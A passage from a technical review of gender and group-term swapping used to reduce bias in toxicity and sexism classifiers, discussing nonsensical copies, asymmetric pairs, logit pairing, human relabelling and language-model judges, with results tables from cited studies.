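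*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) is the recent test closest to toxicity detection. Bauer and colleagues took 2,649 Dutch social media posts that mention a social group and swapped the group for others of the same kind, covering nationality and religion as well as gender. They then trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on the results. With their dictionary-based swap, accuracy rose from 75% to 79%. The share of posts flagged as offensive that really were offensive rose from 63% to 79%, but the share of offensive posts that the classifier caught fell from 91% to 80%. They report that fairness also improved on average. But the swapped data were nearly eight times as large as the original set, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the balance between groups.

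Karri, Mallireddy and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* that simple swapping cut a gender gap in accuracy from 7.2% to 0.7%, but only on short, artificial sentences.

Other researchers apply the swap to the unlabelled text that language models are trained on. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, a language model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They went back to an early stage of its training, changed the pronouns to the less expected gender in documents that mentioned certain stereotyped occupations, and repeated that stretch of training. At both model sizes they tried, the model then relied less on stereotypes when working out whom a pronoun referred to. Few teams can retrain a language model from an early stage, but continuing to train a finished one takes less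 computation. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) does this with BERT and three related models, using gender-balanced text made by swapping, so that a classifier built on them starts with less bias.

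## Finding and repairing swapped sentences that make no sense

A program that swaps gendered words does not check whether the result means anything. Some of its copies are ungrammatical, absurd or false, and others are only half swapped:

| Failure | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form of a word | "She kissed her friend's cheek." | "He kissed him friend's cheek." |
| Wrong meaning of a word | "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" | "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy" |
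| Impossible or very rare event | "She gives birth." | "He gives birth." |
| False fact about a real person | a man wrote "King Bob's New Clothes" | a woman wrote "Queen Lula's New Clothes" |
| Missed pronoun | "Laura … teaching herself some Python" | "Anthony … teaching herself some Python" |
| Missed name | "When he was just a kid, Mark …" | "When she was just a kid, Mark …" |
| Missed description | "The bridesmaids helped her zip up her wedding dress." | "The groomsmen helped him zip up his wedding dress." |

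The examples with the degrees, the book title, "Anthony" and "Mark" come from *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023). The examples were taken from short professional biographies and swapped using the word and name lists of Hall Maudslay and colleagues. The wedding dress example comes from Karri and Mallireddy.

Many of these failures start in the word list, which includes "bachelor" as a word for an unmarried man but omits "himself" and "herself". In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) criticise published lists that include animals such as "cow" and "bull", because a program using them could turn a bull market into a cow market. A better list prevents such errors, but no list can prevent "He gives birth", because each word in it is a correct replacement.

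Words that the swap misses harm the method more than nonsensical swaps do, because each copy repeats the missed words with the same label, which leaves their correlation with that label as strong as before.

### Where "He gives birth" comes from

Researchers often cite this sentence as an objection to gender swapping, and the citations form a chain. Zhang and colleagues give "He gives birth" as an example of a meaningless copy and credit it to a literature review by Sun, Gaut and colleagues, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019). Sun and colleagues warn that blind swapping can turn "she gave birth" into "he gave birth", and credit the example to *Analyze, Detect and Remove Gender Stereotyping from Bollywood Movies* (2018), by Madaan and colleagues. That paper is about the plots and posters of Hindi films, not labelled sentences for a classifier. According to Sun and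 colleagues, Madaan and colleagues swapped the lead actor and the lead actress in a network of facts drawn from each film, and reported no measure of how well this worked.

*CORGI-PM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim that swapping tends to create nonsensical sentences, citing the review, and uses it to justify a Chinese dataset in which people rewrote the biased sentences by hand. But the swapped sentences it presents as nonsensical are mostly fluent. For example, one changes an all-male science and engineering team to a team of women, and another describes a man as modern enough to wear gold high heels.

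A swapped sentence can sound odd simply because it goes against a stereotype, and producing such sentences is the purpose of swapping. Reviewers therefore need a narrower test than whether a sentence sounds odd, such as whether a fluent speaker could mean it. Even the standard example of a nonsensical swap, a man giving birth, is rare but possible, since some transgender men give birth.

### Languages with grammatical gender

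In English, gender shows mainly in pronouns, names and a few nouns. Many other languages sort all their nouns into classes, and other words in the sentence have to match the noun's class. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reports that the number of classes ranges from two, in languages such as French, Hindi and Latvian, to several tens in Bantu languages.

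In languages with grammatical gender, swapping one noun is not enough. The Spanish for "The teacher is tired" is "El profesor está cansado" for a man and "La profesora está cansada" for a woman, so the article, noun and adjective all change. In Hindi, many verb forms change too. The word list also has to exclude most nouns, because their gender doesn't depend on anyone's sex. The Spanish word for "table" is always feminine, and so is "la persona" (the person), even when it refers to a man.

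Grammar can also reveal the writer's gender. In French, "I am happy" is "Je suis heureux" if the writer is a man and "Je suis heureuse" if the writer is a woman. The program therefore needs a rule for whether to swap the writer's gender along with that of the people in the text. Names are also difficult because their gender can depend on the language. Stańczak and Augenstein point out that "Andrea" is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in German or Spanish.

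Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues proposed a method for such languages in 2019. As Tokpo and Calders describe it, the method uses each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tags and a tree that links each word to the one it depends on. A program can use these to find the adjectives that modify a swapped noun and change them to match. The method does not handle names, and Tokpo and Calders add that it can still produce ungrammatical sentences in English.

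### How often swapping goes wrong

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues quantify the problem they describe. Tokpo and Calders offer two indirect measurements, one of fluency and one of missed swaps.

They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words of a text poorly. Swapping words and names raised average perplexity from 56.6 to 59.8 on the biographies, and it rose from 100.8 to 109.5 on forum comments from Jigsaw. Most copies are therefore about as predictable as their originals, although an average can hide a few very bad ones.

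To check for missed swaps, they had a classifier predict the gender of each copy. It gave the new gender an average probability of 98.7% on the biographies and 75.7% on the forum comments. However, it also gave the wrong gender an average probability of 21.3% on the original forum comments. If it is equally unsure about the copies, perfect swapping would score 78.7%, and the 3-point shortfall means that roughly 5% of the comments kept their original gender. Without name swapping, the estimate is 7%.

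A team can estimate how often nonsense occurs in its own data by reading a random sample of copies. If 10 out of 200 are nonsense, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Whoever reads the sample should also note each copy's label and whether any fault is an absurdity or a missed word, because these two faults have different effects.

### Whether nonsense harms the classifier

Swapped sentences that make no sense may harm a classifier in two ways. Training on them takes up time and a small model's limited capacity. The nonsense also makes them recognisable as copies, and a classifier that can recognise copies can keep its old bias on all other sentences.

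Suppose a training set has equal numbers of texts about women and about men, and 60% of the texts about women are sexist, compared with 20% of those about men. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each text brings both shares to 40%. But if the classifier could recognise every copy, it could learn one rule for natural text, where the shares are still 60% and 20%, and the opposite rule for copies. The swapping would then have achieved nothing, because all live comments are natural text.

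Usually only some copies are recognisable. If d is the original gap between the two shares and q is the proportion of copies that the classifier can recognise, the gap that remains among natural-looking texts is

d × q / (2 − q)

This assumes that a copy's label is unrelated to how recognisable the copy is. A gap of 40 points shrinks to about 2 points if 10% of the copies are recognisable and to 13 if half are, but stays at 40 if all of them are. A few absurd sentences therefore do little harm in this way, but a flaw or style shared by every copy could do a lot.

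The counterargument is that an absurd copy usually still has the right label. "He gave birth this morning and we're all so happy" is as harmless as the original. It also gives the classifier one more harmless text with "he" in it, which is the purpose of the swap.

The experiment most relevant to this dispute replaced group names with random words. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on about 27,000 posts from Gab and 11,000 from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They used logit pairing, which adds a penalty to the training error whenever a sentence and its altered copy get different scores, rather than adding the copies as labelled examples. The table compares several ways of making the copies. "Spread" is the standard deviation, across group names, of the false positive rate on harmless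 sentences from the New York Times.

| Copies used | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Spread, Gab | Spread, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.3 | 78.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| random words in place of the group | 66.5 | 80.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| other groups of the same kind | 62.1 | 80.3 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| any other group, harmless posts only | 70.0 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| only copies at least as probable as the original | 73.3 | 82.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

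Swapping in random words made false positives much more even across groups on both datasets, so a copy does not need to make sense to weaken the link between a group's name and the label. On Gab, random words also lowered F1 by almost seven points, but replacing one racial group with another lowered it by 11, even though the resulting sentences made far more sense. Something other than fluency must therefore explain much of the loss.

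One version of Tokpo and Calders's rewriting program, described below, left about half of the forum comments with their original gender, by the same estimate as before. A toxicity classifier trained with those copies still had a gap of 0.82 between its true positive rates for men and women, compared with 0.94 without any copies. Ordinary word swapping, which missed about 5%, cut the gap to 0.02. The faulty copies were also the least fluent, so missed swaps may not explain the whole difference. The results still suggest checking whether the gender changed before checking whether the sentence reads well.

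### Leaving sentences out

The easiest repair is an exclusion list. The program does not make swapped copies of sentences that contain, say, "pregnant", "gave birth" or "prostate", and it leaves the names of degrees and the titles of books unchanged. If anyone will use the data for more than training a classifier, it is safer to leave out texts about real people, because their swapped copies contain false claims.

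Leaving some texts unswapped can upset the balance that swapping is meant to produce. Suppose full swapping would give 1,000 texts about each gender, with 400 sexist texts in each group. If the program makes no swapped copies of 100 harmless comments about pregnant women, only 900 texts about men remain. The sexist share is then 44.4% for men and 40% for women. Adding 100 ordinary harmless comments about men restores the balance without removing any data. Deleting the 100 original comments would also restore it, but the classifier would then be trained without real examples of a kind of comment that will appear again in use.

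A program can also filter copies without a list, by using a language model to calculate how probable each copy is and dropping the improbable ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept a copy only if GPT-2, a language model from 2019, assigned it a probability at least as high as its original's. This gave the best F1 on both datasets, and they attribute the gain to removing noisy copies. However, their closest unfiltered version used only harmless posts, so filtering was not the only difference.

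If a team added the copies to the training set, the same rule would make the data more stereotyped. For most pairs, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to one sentence than the other, so the rule allows swaps in only one direction. If "She is a nurse" is more probable than "He is a nurse", the program would turn male nurses into female ones and never the reverse. Logit pairing avoids this problem because it brings the two scores closer regardless of which sentence was the original.

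Probability is also a weak guide to what people find acceptable. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues showed annotators, who were also co-authors, a sentence with two possible replacements for the group and asked which better preserved the sentence's hatefulness and likelihood. The annotators agreed with GPT-2's ranking 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A safer use of probability is to choose which copies people should read. The program could rank the copies by how far each one's probability falls below its original's and send the 2% with the largest drops to reviewers. If the reviewers remove any copies, someone should then recount the labels for each gender.

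### Training a model to rewrite

A rewriting model can repair a sentence that a filter would throw away. Tokpo and Calders built one in these steps:

1. Swap the words and names in text from Wikipedia with an ordinary list.
2. Use ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that don't belong, to find and blank out implausible words.
3. Have a second model, BART, fill the blanks.
4. Drop every copy whose gender has not changed, according to a classifier.
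5. Train BART on the remaining pairs of original and copy, with a penalty if its output keeps the original gender.

The finished model can swap words that were never on the list. It changed "Mark" to "Helen" and "himself" to "herself", and it left "Bachelor of Science" unchanged. Steps 2 to 4 matter a great deal, because the version trained on uncorrected copies left half of the comments unswapped.

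To test the effect on bias, Tokpo and Calders trained BERT on two tasks. One was to tell whether a biography belonged to a job that mostly men or mostly women do, and the other was to detect toxic forum comments. They chose the samples to exaggerate the bias, so that 72% of the comments about women were toxic and 25% of those about men. The table gives the gaps between the two genders' error rates, where 0 is best:

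| Copies | True positives, biographies | False positives, biographies | True positives, comments | False positives, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| swapped words | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| swapped words and names | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.126 |
| rewriting model | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.161 |

The rewriting model did slightly better on the biographies, but on the toxicity data, ordinary swapping with names left smaller gaps on both measures. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, so they don't show that rewriting is worse. But they give no reason to build a rewriting model for toxicity data.

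The rewriting model also made mistakes. It changed a "Bachelor of Nursing" to a "Master of Nursing", altered the same book titles as the word list, and turned "I couldn't read an article" into "I didn't even read an article". Its versions of the forum comments had a perplexity of 92.8, lower than the originals' 100.8. Tokpo and Calders attribute the originals' higher perplexity partly to typing and grammar mistakes. Copies without such mistakes read better, but a classifier may be able to tell them from the originals because the mistakes are missing.

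### Rewriting with large language models

A large language model can do the same job from a written instruction. Karri and Mallireddy had GPT-4 write two gender-changed paraphrases of each sentence, keeping the meaning and the label. Automatic checks then confirmed the gender and the label, and people read about 5% of what passed. The paper promotes this method, LGSA, over plain swapping, but its own results are mixed:

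| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| with plain swapping | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| with GPT-4 paraphrases | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 1.9 points |

Plain swapping left a smaller gender gap than the paraphrases did, but gave lower accuracy. Neither result means much, because the classifier's task was to tell whether a sentence mentions "cash", which a word search does perfectly.

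The three rows also seem to come from different test sets. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for men and women, weighted by the number of sentences about each. The published figures imply that about 74% of the test sentences in the first row are about men, at most 14% in the second and about 47% in the third. The test sets may also be very small. The figures in the first row exactly match a test set of 69 sentences about men and 23 about women, with three errors in total.

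One of the paper's showcase examples starts from a sentence about an obstetrician and a female patient in her third trimester. Plain swapping makes the patient male. GPT-4's version makes sense because it keeps "the pregnant patient" and "her third trimester", but this leaves the patient female, so it is not a swap.

One of the checks would be harmful on toxicity data, where copies of abusive texts have to stay abusive. Karri and Mallireddy discard every paraphrase that a toxicity detector flags, and they tell GPT-4 not to use toxic language. In the earlier example, where 60% of the texts about women and 20% of those about men are sexist, such a filter could remove every sexist copy. The sexist shares would then be 33% and 14%, leaving almost half of the original gap.

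Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, swapped gendered words in news commentary and had Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, rephrase each copy with more context. To filter the results, they sampled several rephrasings of each copy, grouped those with the same meaning, and dropped the 30% of copies for which the model they wanted to improve was most uncertain about the meaning.

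They continued training several language models on the remaining text. In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a stereotyped sentence above one that goes against the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one.

| | Stereotype score, BERT | Language score, BERT | Stereotype score, GPT-2 | Language score, GPT-2 |
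|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| rephrasing and filter | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language ability by 11 points, and rephrasing recovered most of them. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same news text without swaps, so some of the loss may be unrelated to awkward copies. Görge and colleagues criticise this omission in much of the research on removing bias.

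The advantage mostly disappeared in the classification tests, which matter more to someone who wants a classifier. After further training on the biographies, the models showed about the same gender gap with either kind of copy. Accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews was equal or slightly better with the rephrased text. Fluent copies seem to matter much less for models that classify text than for models that produce or judge it. Parihar and colleagues also warn that their filter may remove useful complex copies.

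Görge and colleagues give the language model a smaller role. Their program still swaps words using lists, and a model helps choose replacements that fit the grammar and context. They limit the model to narrow subtasks that people can check, so that its own biases are less likely to enter the text. This improved the quality of the data, but models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on the repaired text did not consistently do better on tests of bias.

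For labelled comments, these results support swapping words first, then having a language model correct only the copies that fail a check, with as few changes as possible. If a model rephrases every copy and none of the originals, its style distinguishes the copies from the originals, and by the formula above the gap does not shrink at all. Correcting only a few per cent of the copies avoids this. Checking 100,000 copies would cost about $100 at the $0.001 per comment that Hakimi and colleagues paid for machine labels.

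## Dealing with sentences whose correct label changes with the group

A swapped sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong label. On many internet forums, "That's so gay" is an insult. A program that changes "gay" to "straight" and copies the label adds "That's so straight" to the training set as a toxic comment, although few people use "straight" as an insult. Changing "black" to "white" can also turn a harmless comment about "black power" into one about "white power", a white supremacist slogan, that is still labeled harmless.

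Both examples come from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018). A text and its counterfactual copy form an asymmetric pair if their correct labels differ. Such pairs violate the assumption that changing only the group leaves the label unchanged, and checks for nonsensical copies don't find them. Lists of protected phrases may not help either. Demir and colleagues' program leaves "White House" unchanged because "white" doesn't describe a person there, but it does in "white power", so the same rule may not protect that phrase.

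### Which groups the errors fall on

Most toxic comments contain some sign of toxicity besides the group's name, such as a swear word or a threat, but attacks that rely on a stereotype often don't. In "That's so gay", the only sign is the word "gay", so a classifier that has learned to ignore which group a text mentions can't distinguish the insult from "That's so straight".

Whether the classifier flags both sentences or neither depends on which label is more common across the two. Suppose the training set contains "That's so gay" 80 times, always labeled toxic, and "That's so straight" 20 times, always labeled harmless. After adding copies with the group term swapped and the label unchanged, each sentence appears 100 times and is labeled toxic 80 times, so the classifier flags both.

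Suppose that a phrase insults one group but is harmless about four others, and that 20 comments use it about each of the five. If the program copies every comment and its label to all the other groups, each version appears 100 times but is labeled toxic in only 20 of them. The classifier then passes all five versions, including the insult, so it misses attacks on the group that the stereotype is about. The more groups a program swaps between, the more likely the harmless versions are to outnumber the insult.

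### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three ways of making a classifier treat groups alike. They trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and used the 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues. They randomly chose 35 of the 47 single-word terms for training and held out the other 12 to test whether the benefit extended to groups not on the training list. They averaged every result over ten training runs.

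They measured bias by the counterfactual token fairness gap. If f(x) is the score for a comment x, and x′ is a version of it with another identity term, then

gap(x) = average over all x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

The ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, so the difference for this pair is 0.96.

Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so that the classifier knows a comment mentions some group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies with the original's label. Logit pairing instead penalises differences between the scores of a comment and its copy. Training minimises

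Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ average over x′ of |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the usual cross-entropy, g(x) is the logit (the natural logarithm of the odds that the score implies), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To save computation, the program draws one random x′ per comment at each step.

In the example above, the scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty at λ = 1 is 7.8. If the two sentences were an asymmetric pair and those scores were right, giving both a score of 0.5 would still produce a lower loss, because the penalty would be zero and the total cross-entropy only 1.4. Pairing at this weight therefore equalises scores even where they should differ.

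The table shows the average gaps. The comments have at most ten words or word fragments and come from another forum, where identity terms are more common. The synthetic sentences are templates.

| Method | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Synthetic harmless sentences | Harmless comments, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
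| augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| pairing on harmless texts only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.095 |

Augmentation reduced the gap on harmless comments by only 9% and widened it on synthetic harmless sentences, which the paper does not explain. The effect may have been weak because each term received too few copies. If each comment gets one copy with a random term, "gay" receives only about one in 34 of the copies made from comments about other groups. Most of the texts containing "gay" may then still be the originals, which are mostly toxic.

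None of the methods narrowed the gap much on the held-out terms. Augmentation reduced it from 0.091 to 0.087, and the strongest pairing of methods removed only a sixth of it. A team therefore can't train on a short list of groups and expect the other groups to benefit.

A small gap also doesn't mean that the scores are right. These are the scores for "Some people are ___" with four different words in the gap:

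| Method | gay | straight | Muslim | Christian (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness has a gap of zero on the training terms, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it flags the first three sentences, which are all harmless. Pairing gives all four sentences low scores, as a moderator would want.

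### What pairing costs

The AUC on the ordinary test set was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so by that measure improving fairness barely affected performance. But comments that mention a group are a small part of that test set. Among those comments, the methods that narrowed the gap passed more of the harmless ones and missed more of the toxic ones. At λ = 5, the model treated harmless comments about different groups more equally, with the average difference between two terms' true negative rates falling from 0.084 to 0.041. It treated toxic comments less equally, as the average difference between true positive rates rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

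Garg and colleagues examined individual errors to find out why. The strongest pairing model missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had asymmetric counterparts. The pairing model also corrected 20 of the ordinary classifier's errors, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

Asymmetric pairs account for about a third of the newly missed comments, which the paper calls a large chunk of the loss. But even without those 27, the model newly missed 56 comments and newly caught only 20. Many of the 56 may have fallen below the fixed cut-off of 0.5 because pairing lowered the scores of texts containing the most suspect terms. A lower cut-off could recover some of them, but it can't separate "That's so gay" from "That's so straight" once the model scores them alike.

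### Altering only harmless texts

Garg and colleagues proposed avoiding asymmetric pairs by making copies only of non-toxic comments. For example, a phrase may insult one of 50 groups but be harmless about the rest. Swapping the other groups into the insult gives all 49 copies the wrong label, while starting from a harmless version mislabels only the one copy that names the insulted group.

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, used the same restriction, because many toxic comments in their data become harmless when a slur is removed. They took harmless forum comments that mention Islam and removed the mention of the religion. Three of the paper's authors rated the results and judged that the label still fitted 100% of the copies made by word substitution and 96% of those written by a language model.

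But these copies all moved away from a group that people often attack, for example by turning "Islamic" into "Christian". Fryer and colleagues chose this direction partly for safety, to avoid asking a model to write about marginalised groups. Copies that move towards such a group are the risky ones. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a complaint that a movie "is so old", which becomes toxic if "gay" replaces "old".

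The rule is also much weaker for gender swapping. With only two groups, a harmless original has just one copy, which may be an insult. For example, "He belongs in the kitchen" becomes "She belongs in the kitchen" but keeps its harmless label. Another drawback of labelled copies is that they leave much of the original gap between the groups' label shares, as does a filter that removes toxic copies.

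When Garg and colleagues applied logit pairing only to harmless comments, the gap on *toxic* comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, even though the rule should suit pairing better because pairing needs no balanced labels. The cause was in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The network uses the same embedding for "gay" in every sentence, and the easiest way to give harmless sentences equal scores is to make the embeddings of all identity terms nearly the same. The network can then barely distinguish "gay" from "straight" in any sentence, including toxic ones. The average similarity between these embeddings, where 1 means that two point in the same direction, was 0.25 in the ordinary classifier. At λ = 5 it was 0.87 with full pairing and 0.81 with pairing on harmless texts only.

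BERT represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it, so it could in principle keep the two cases apart. The results of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. On the posts from Gab, pairing on harmless texts only left the average difference in logits on neutral templates at 1.98, compared with 1.99 without pairing. On sentences that express stereotypes, it cut the difference from 2.22 to 0.76. This is close to the opposite of what the rule is for. (Not every stereotype makes an asymmetric pair, so some of that equalising may have been right.)

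### Having people relabel the copies

The direct remedy is to ask people whether each copy's label is still correct. In the largest test of this, Dorner and colleagues changed the group mentioned in forum comments, by word replacement or with a language model, and asked crowd workers whether a moderator should treat the two versions alike.

Nine workers judged each pair in a first set of 720, which swapped men with women, Christians with Muslims, or black with white people. The majority said that both sentences deserved equal treatment in 97.5% of the pairs made by word replacement. The figure was 78.8% for a random 500 pairs from the full collection, which also swapped between different kinds of group. The questions were worded slightly differently, and some of the other 21% were failed rewrites, but much of the drop probably comes from swaps across kinds. For example, workers often objected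 when "You boys don't go fishing" became "You Hindus don't go fishing", which can sound mocking. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues similarly note that a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries keeps its label when "Mexicans" becomes "Hispanics" but not when it becomes "women". Swapping only within a kind of group is therefore an easy way to avoid many asymmetric pairs.

One worker's vote per pair is not enough. Dorner and colleagues collected two more votes on each of 500 doubtful pairs that a single worker had approved, and the majority vote rejected 47% of them. At the $0.083 per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, three votes on each of 10,000 copies would cost about $2,500, so relabelling removes much of the price advantage of swapping.

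To reduce the human labeling needed, Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,490 judged pairs to filter the rest. At its normal cut-off, it caught only 29% of the pairs that people would reject. A much stricter cut-off caught 47% but also discarded 13% of the good pairs. Using the filter before logit pairing made no clear difference to the final toxicity classifier. It seemed to help only when the researchers deliberately mixed 10,000 mismatched pairs into their 100,000. Without the filter, those pairs lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments) from 85.9% to 71.1%. With the filter, it was 79.3%, though results varied widely between runs.

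The money may be better spent on having people read only selected copies. Asymmetric pairs mostly come from texts whose label depends on the group's name. A team could replace the identity terms in its toxic comments with a placeholder and score the comments with a classifier trained on text with the same replacement. If a comment still scores high, something else in it is toxic and the copy can probably keep its label. If the score is low, someone should read the copy. Nobody seems to have tested this method. It would also miss harmless originals whose copies become toxic, so those need a separate sample.

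Labels can also depend on who assigns them. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the group a text is about with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but more often missed harm in content about Asian people. Outsiders who relabel the copies may therefore create differences between groups that members of those groups would not recognise.

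### Selecting copies by probability

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also meant their GPT-2 filter to remove asymmetric pairs without human labels. They reasoned that a stereotype fits one group better than others, so swapping the group makes the sentence less probable. They found some evidence for this by taking 500 posts in which the original group was the most probable one, hiding its name, and asking annotators to pick the group from four options. The annotators were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

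But a sentence can become less probable without changing its label, or change its label without becoming less probable. Even with the filter, pairing still brought scores on stereotypes closer together. On the Gab data, the difference in logits fell to 0.75, almost the same as with the harmless-only rule. The paper counts that fall as an improvement, although a classifier that scored asymmetric pairs correctly would keep some of the difference.

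Bauer and colleagues tested a similar filter on Dutch posts, along with a dictionary-based swap and two ways of prompting a language model for copies. On harmless templates such as "hug" followed by a group, all four methods reduced the gap from 0.36 to about 0.01 or less. On toxic templates such as "destroy" followed by a group, the gap rose from 0.11 to between 0.20, with the probability filter, and 0.32. "Destroy" is toxic whichever group follows it, so the trained classifiers had become less consistent across groups on attacks that should be easy to classify. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies added noise. Wrong labels could also have contributed, since a language model free to choose the replacement sometimes wrote copies that no longer matched the label.

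### Language models as judges

A language model could check the labels at far lower cost than people. In *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer checked 100 altered texts that a language-model judge had accepted and found that the original label still fitted 94 of them, including 49 of the 50 forum comments. This is encouraging, but the edits removed many kinds of misleading clue and were not specifically group swaps. With only 50 forum comments, the true error rate for them could be as high as about 11%.

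Model judges do worse when the edits are meant to change the label. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared how several models and people judged whether an edit had flipped a text's label. Even the best kind of model judge differed from the human results by 22.78% on average, and the paper concludes that people need to oversee the process.

To label an asymmetric pair correctly, a judge must recognise that the same words can harm one group more than another. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions such as which of two groups a given assumption would harm more. More capable models were no better at recognising such differences. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at this, so a judge's prompt should omit that instruction.

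Newer work has improved on this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports a prompting method that scored best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B to decide whether a question calls for treating groups differently, which raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Before training, the model was right on only 11.3% of the questions where groups should be treated the same, so using it as a judge would reject most of the good copies. After training, it is still wrong on nearly a third of all the questions.

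Current models can also change their label with the group when the correct label stays the same. In the test by Wang and Song, changing only the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4 Preview and 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, but on only 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash were the two models that missed more hate against women. If they were used as judges, they would mark some hateful copies about women as harmless, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to miss the same kind of hate.

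Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess of missed statements about women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4 Preview's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Anyone who gives a judge a written definition should therefore name every group it is meant to cover and test the judge on matched sentences before trusting its labels.

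### When the group is part of the definition

Asymmetric pairs are exceptions for toxicity but can be the normal case for sexism, because the sexism label depends on gender by definition. Under the annotation rules in *People Make Better Edits* (2023), an attack is sexist if it targets people because of their gender. An insult to someone called Jane is therefore not clearly sexist, since her gender may have nothing to do with it.

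Whether a sentence keeps its label after its gender terms are swapped depends on the definition of sexism. "Men can't drive" is sexist if the definition covers stereotypes about either gender, but not if it covers only those about women. *Call me sexist, but* (2020) takes its definition from psychological scales for measuring sexist attitudes, which at least makes the choice explicit. A team has to choose its definition before it makes any swapped copies.

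Park and colleagues' experiment on sexist tweets could not reveal this problem because its test templates used general insults, which should get the same label whether they mention men or women. Such a test does not penalise a classifier for giving the same label to a sexist stereotype and the harmless sentence produced by swapping the gender.

An alternative is to give the copy the opposite label. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied this with small human edits that turn sexist texts into non-sexist ones, often by changing the gendered word. They replaced half of the non-sexist training examples with such edits and trained BERT. On tweets containing gendered words from another collection, the false negative rate fell from 64% to 33%, but the false positive rate rose from 16% to 37%. On HateCheck's cases about women, the false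 positive rate rose from 32% to 49%.

A small part of that rise may come from the label mix, since the share of sexist texts in training went up from 44% to 50%. The edits may explain the rest, because when two sentences differ only in the word "women" and only one is labelled sexist, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as the reason. Copies that flip the label therefore push a classifier towards relying on the group alone, while copies that keep the label push it towards ignoring the group. Sen and colleagues found that mixing in other kinds of edit, such as adding a negation, reduced the false positives.

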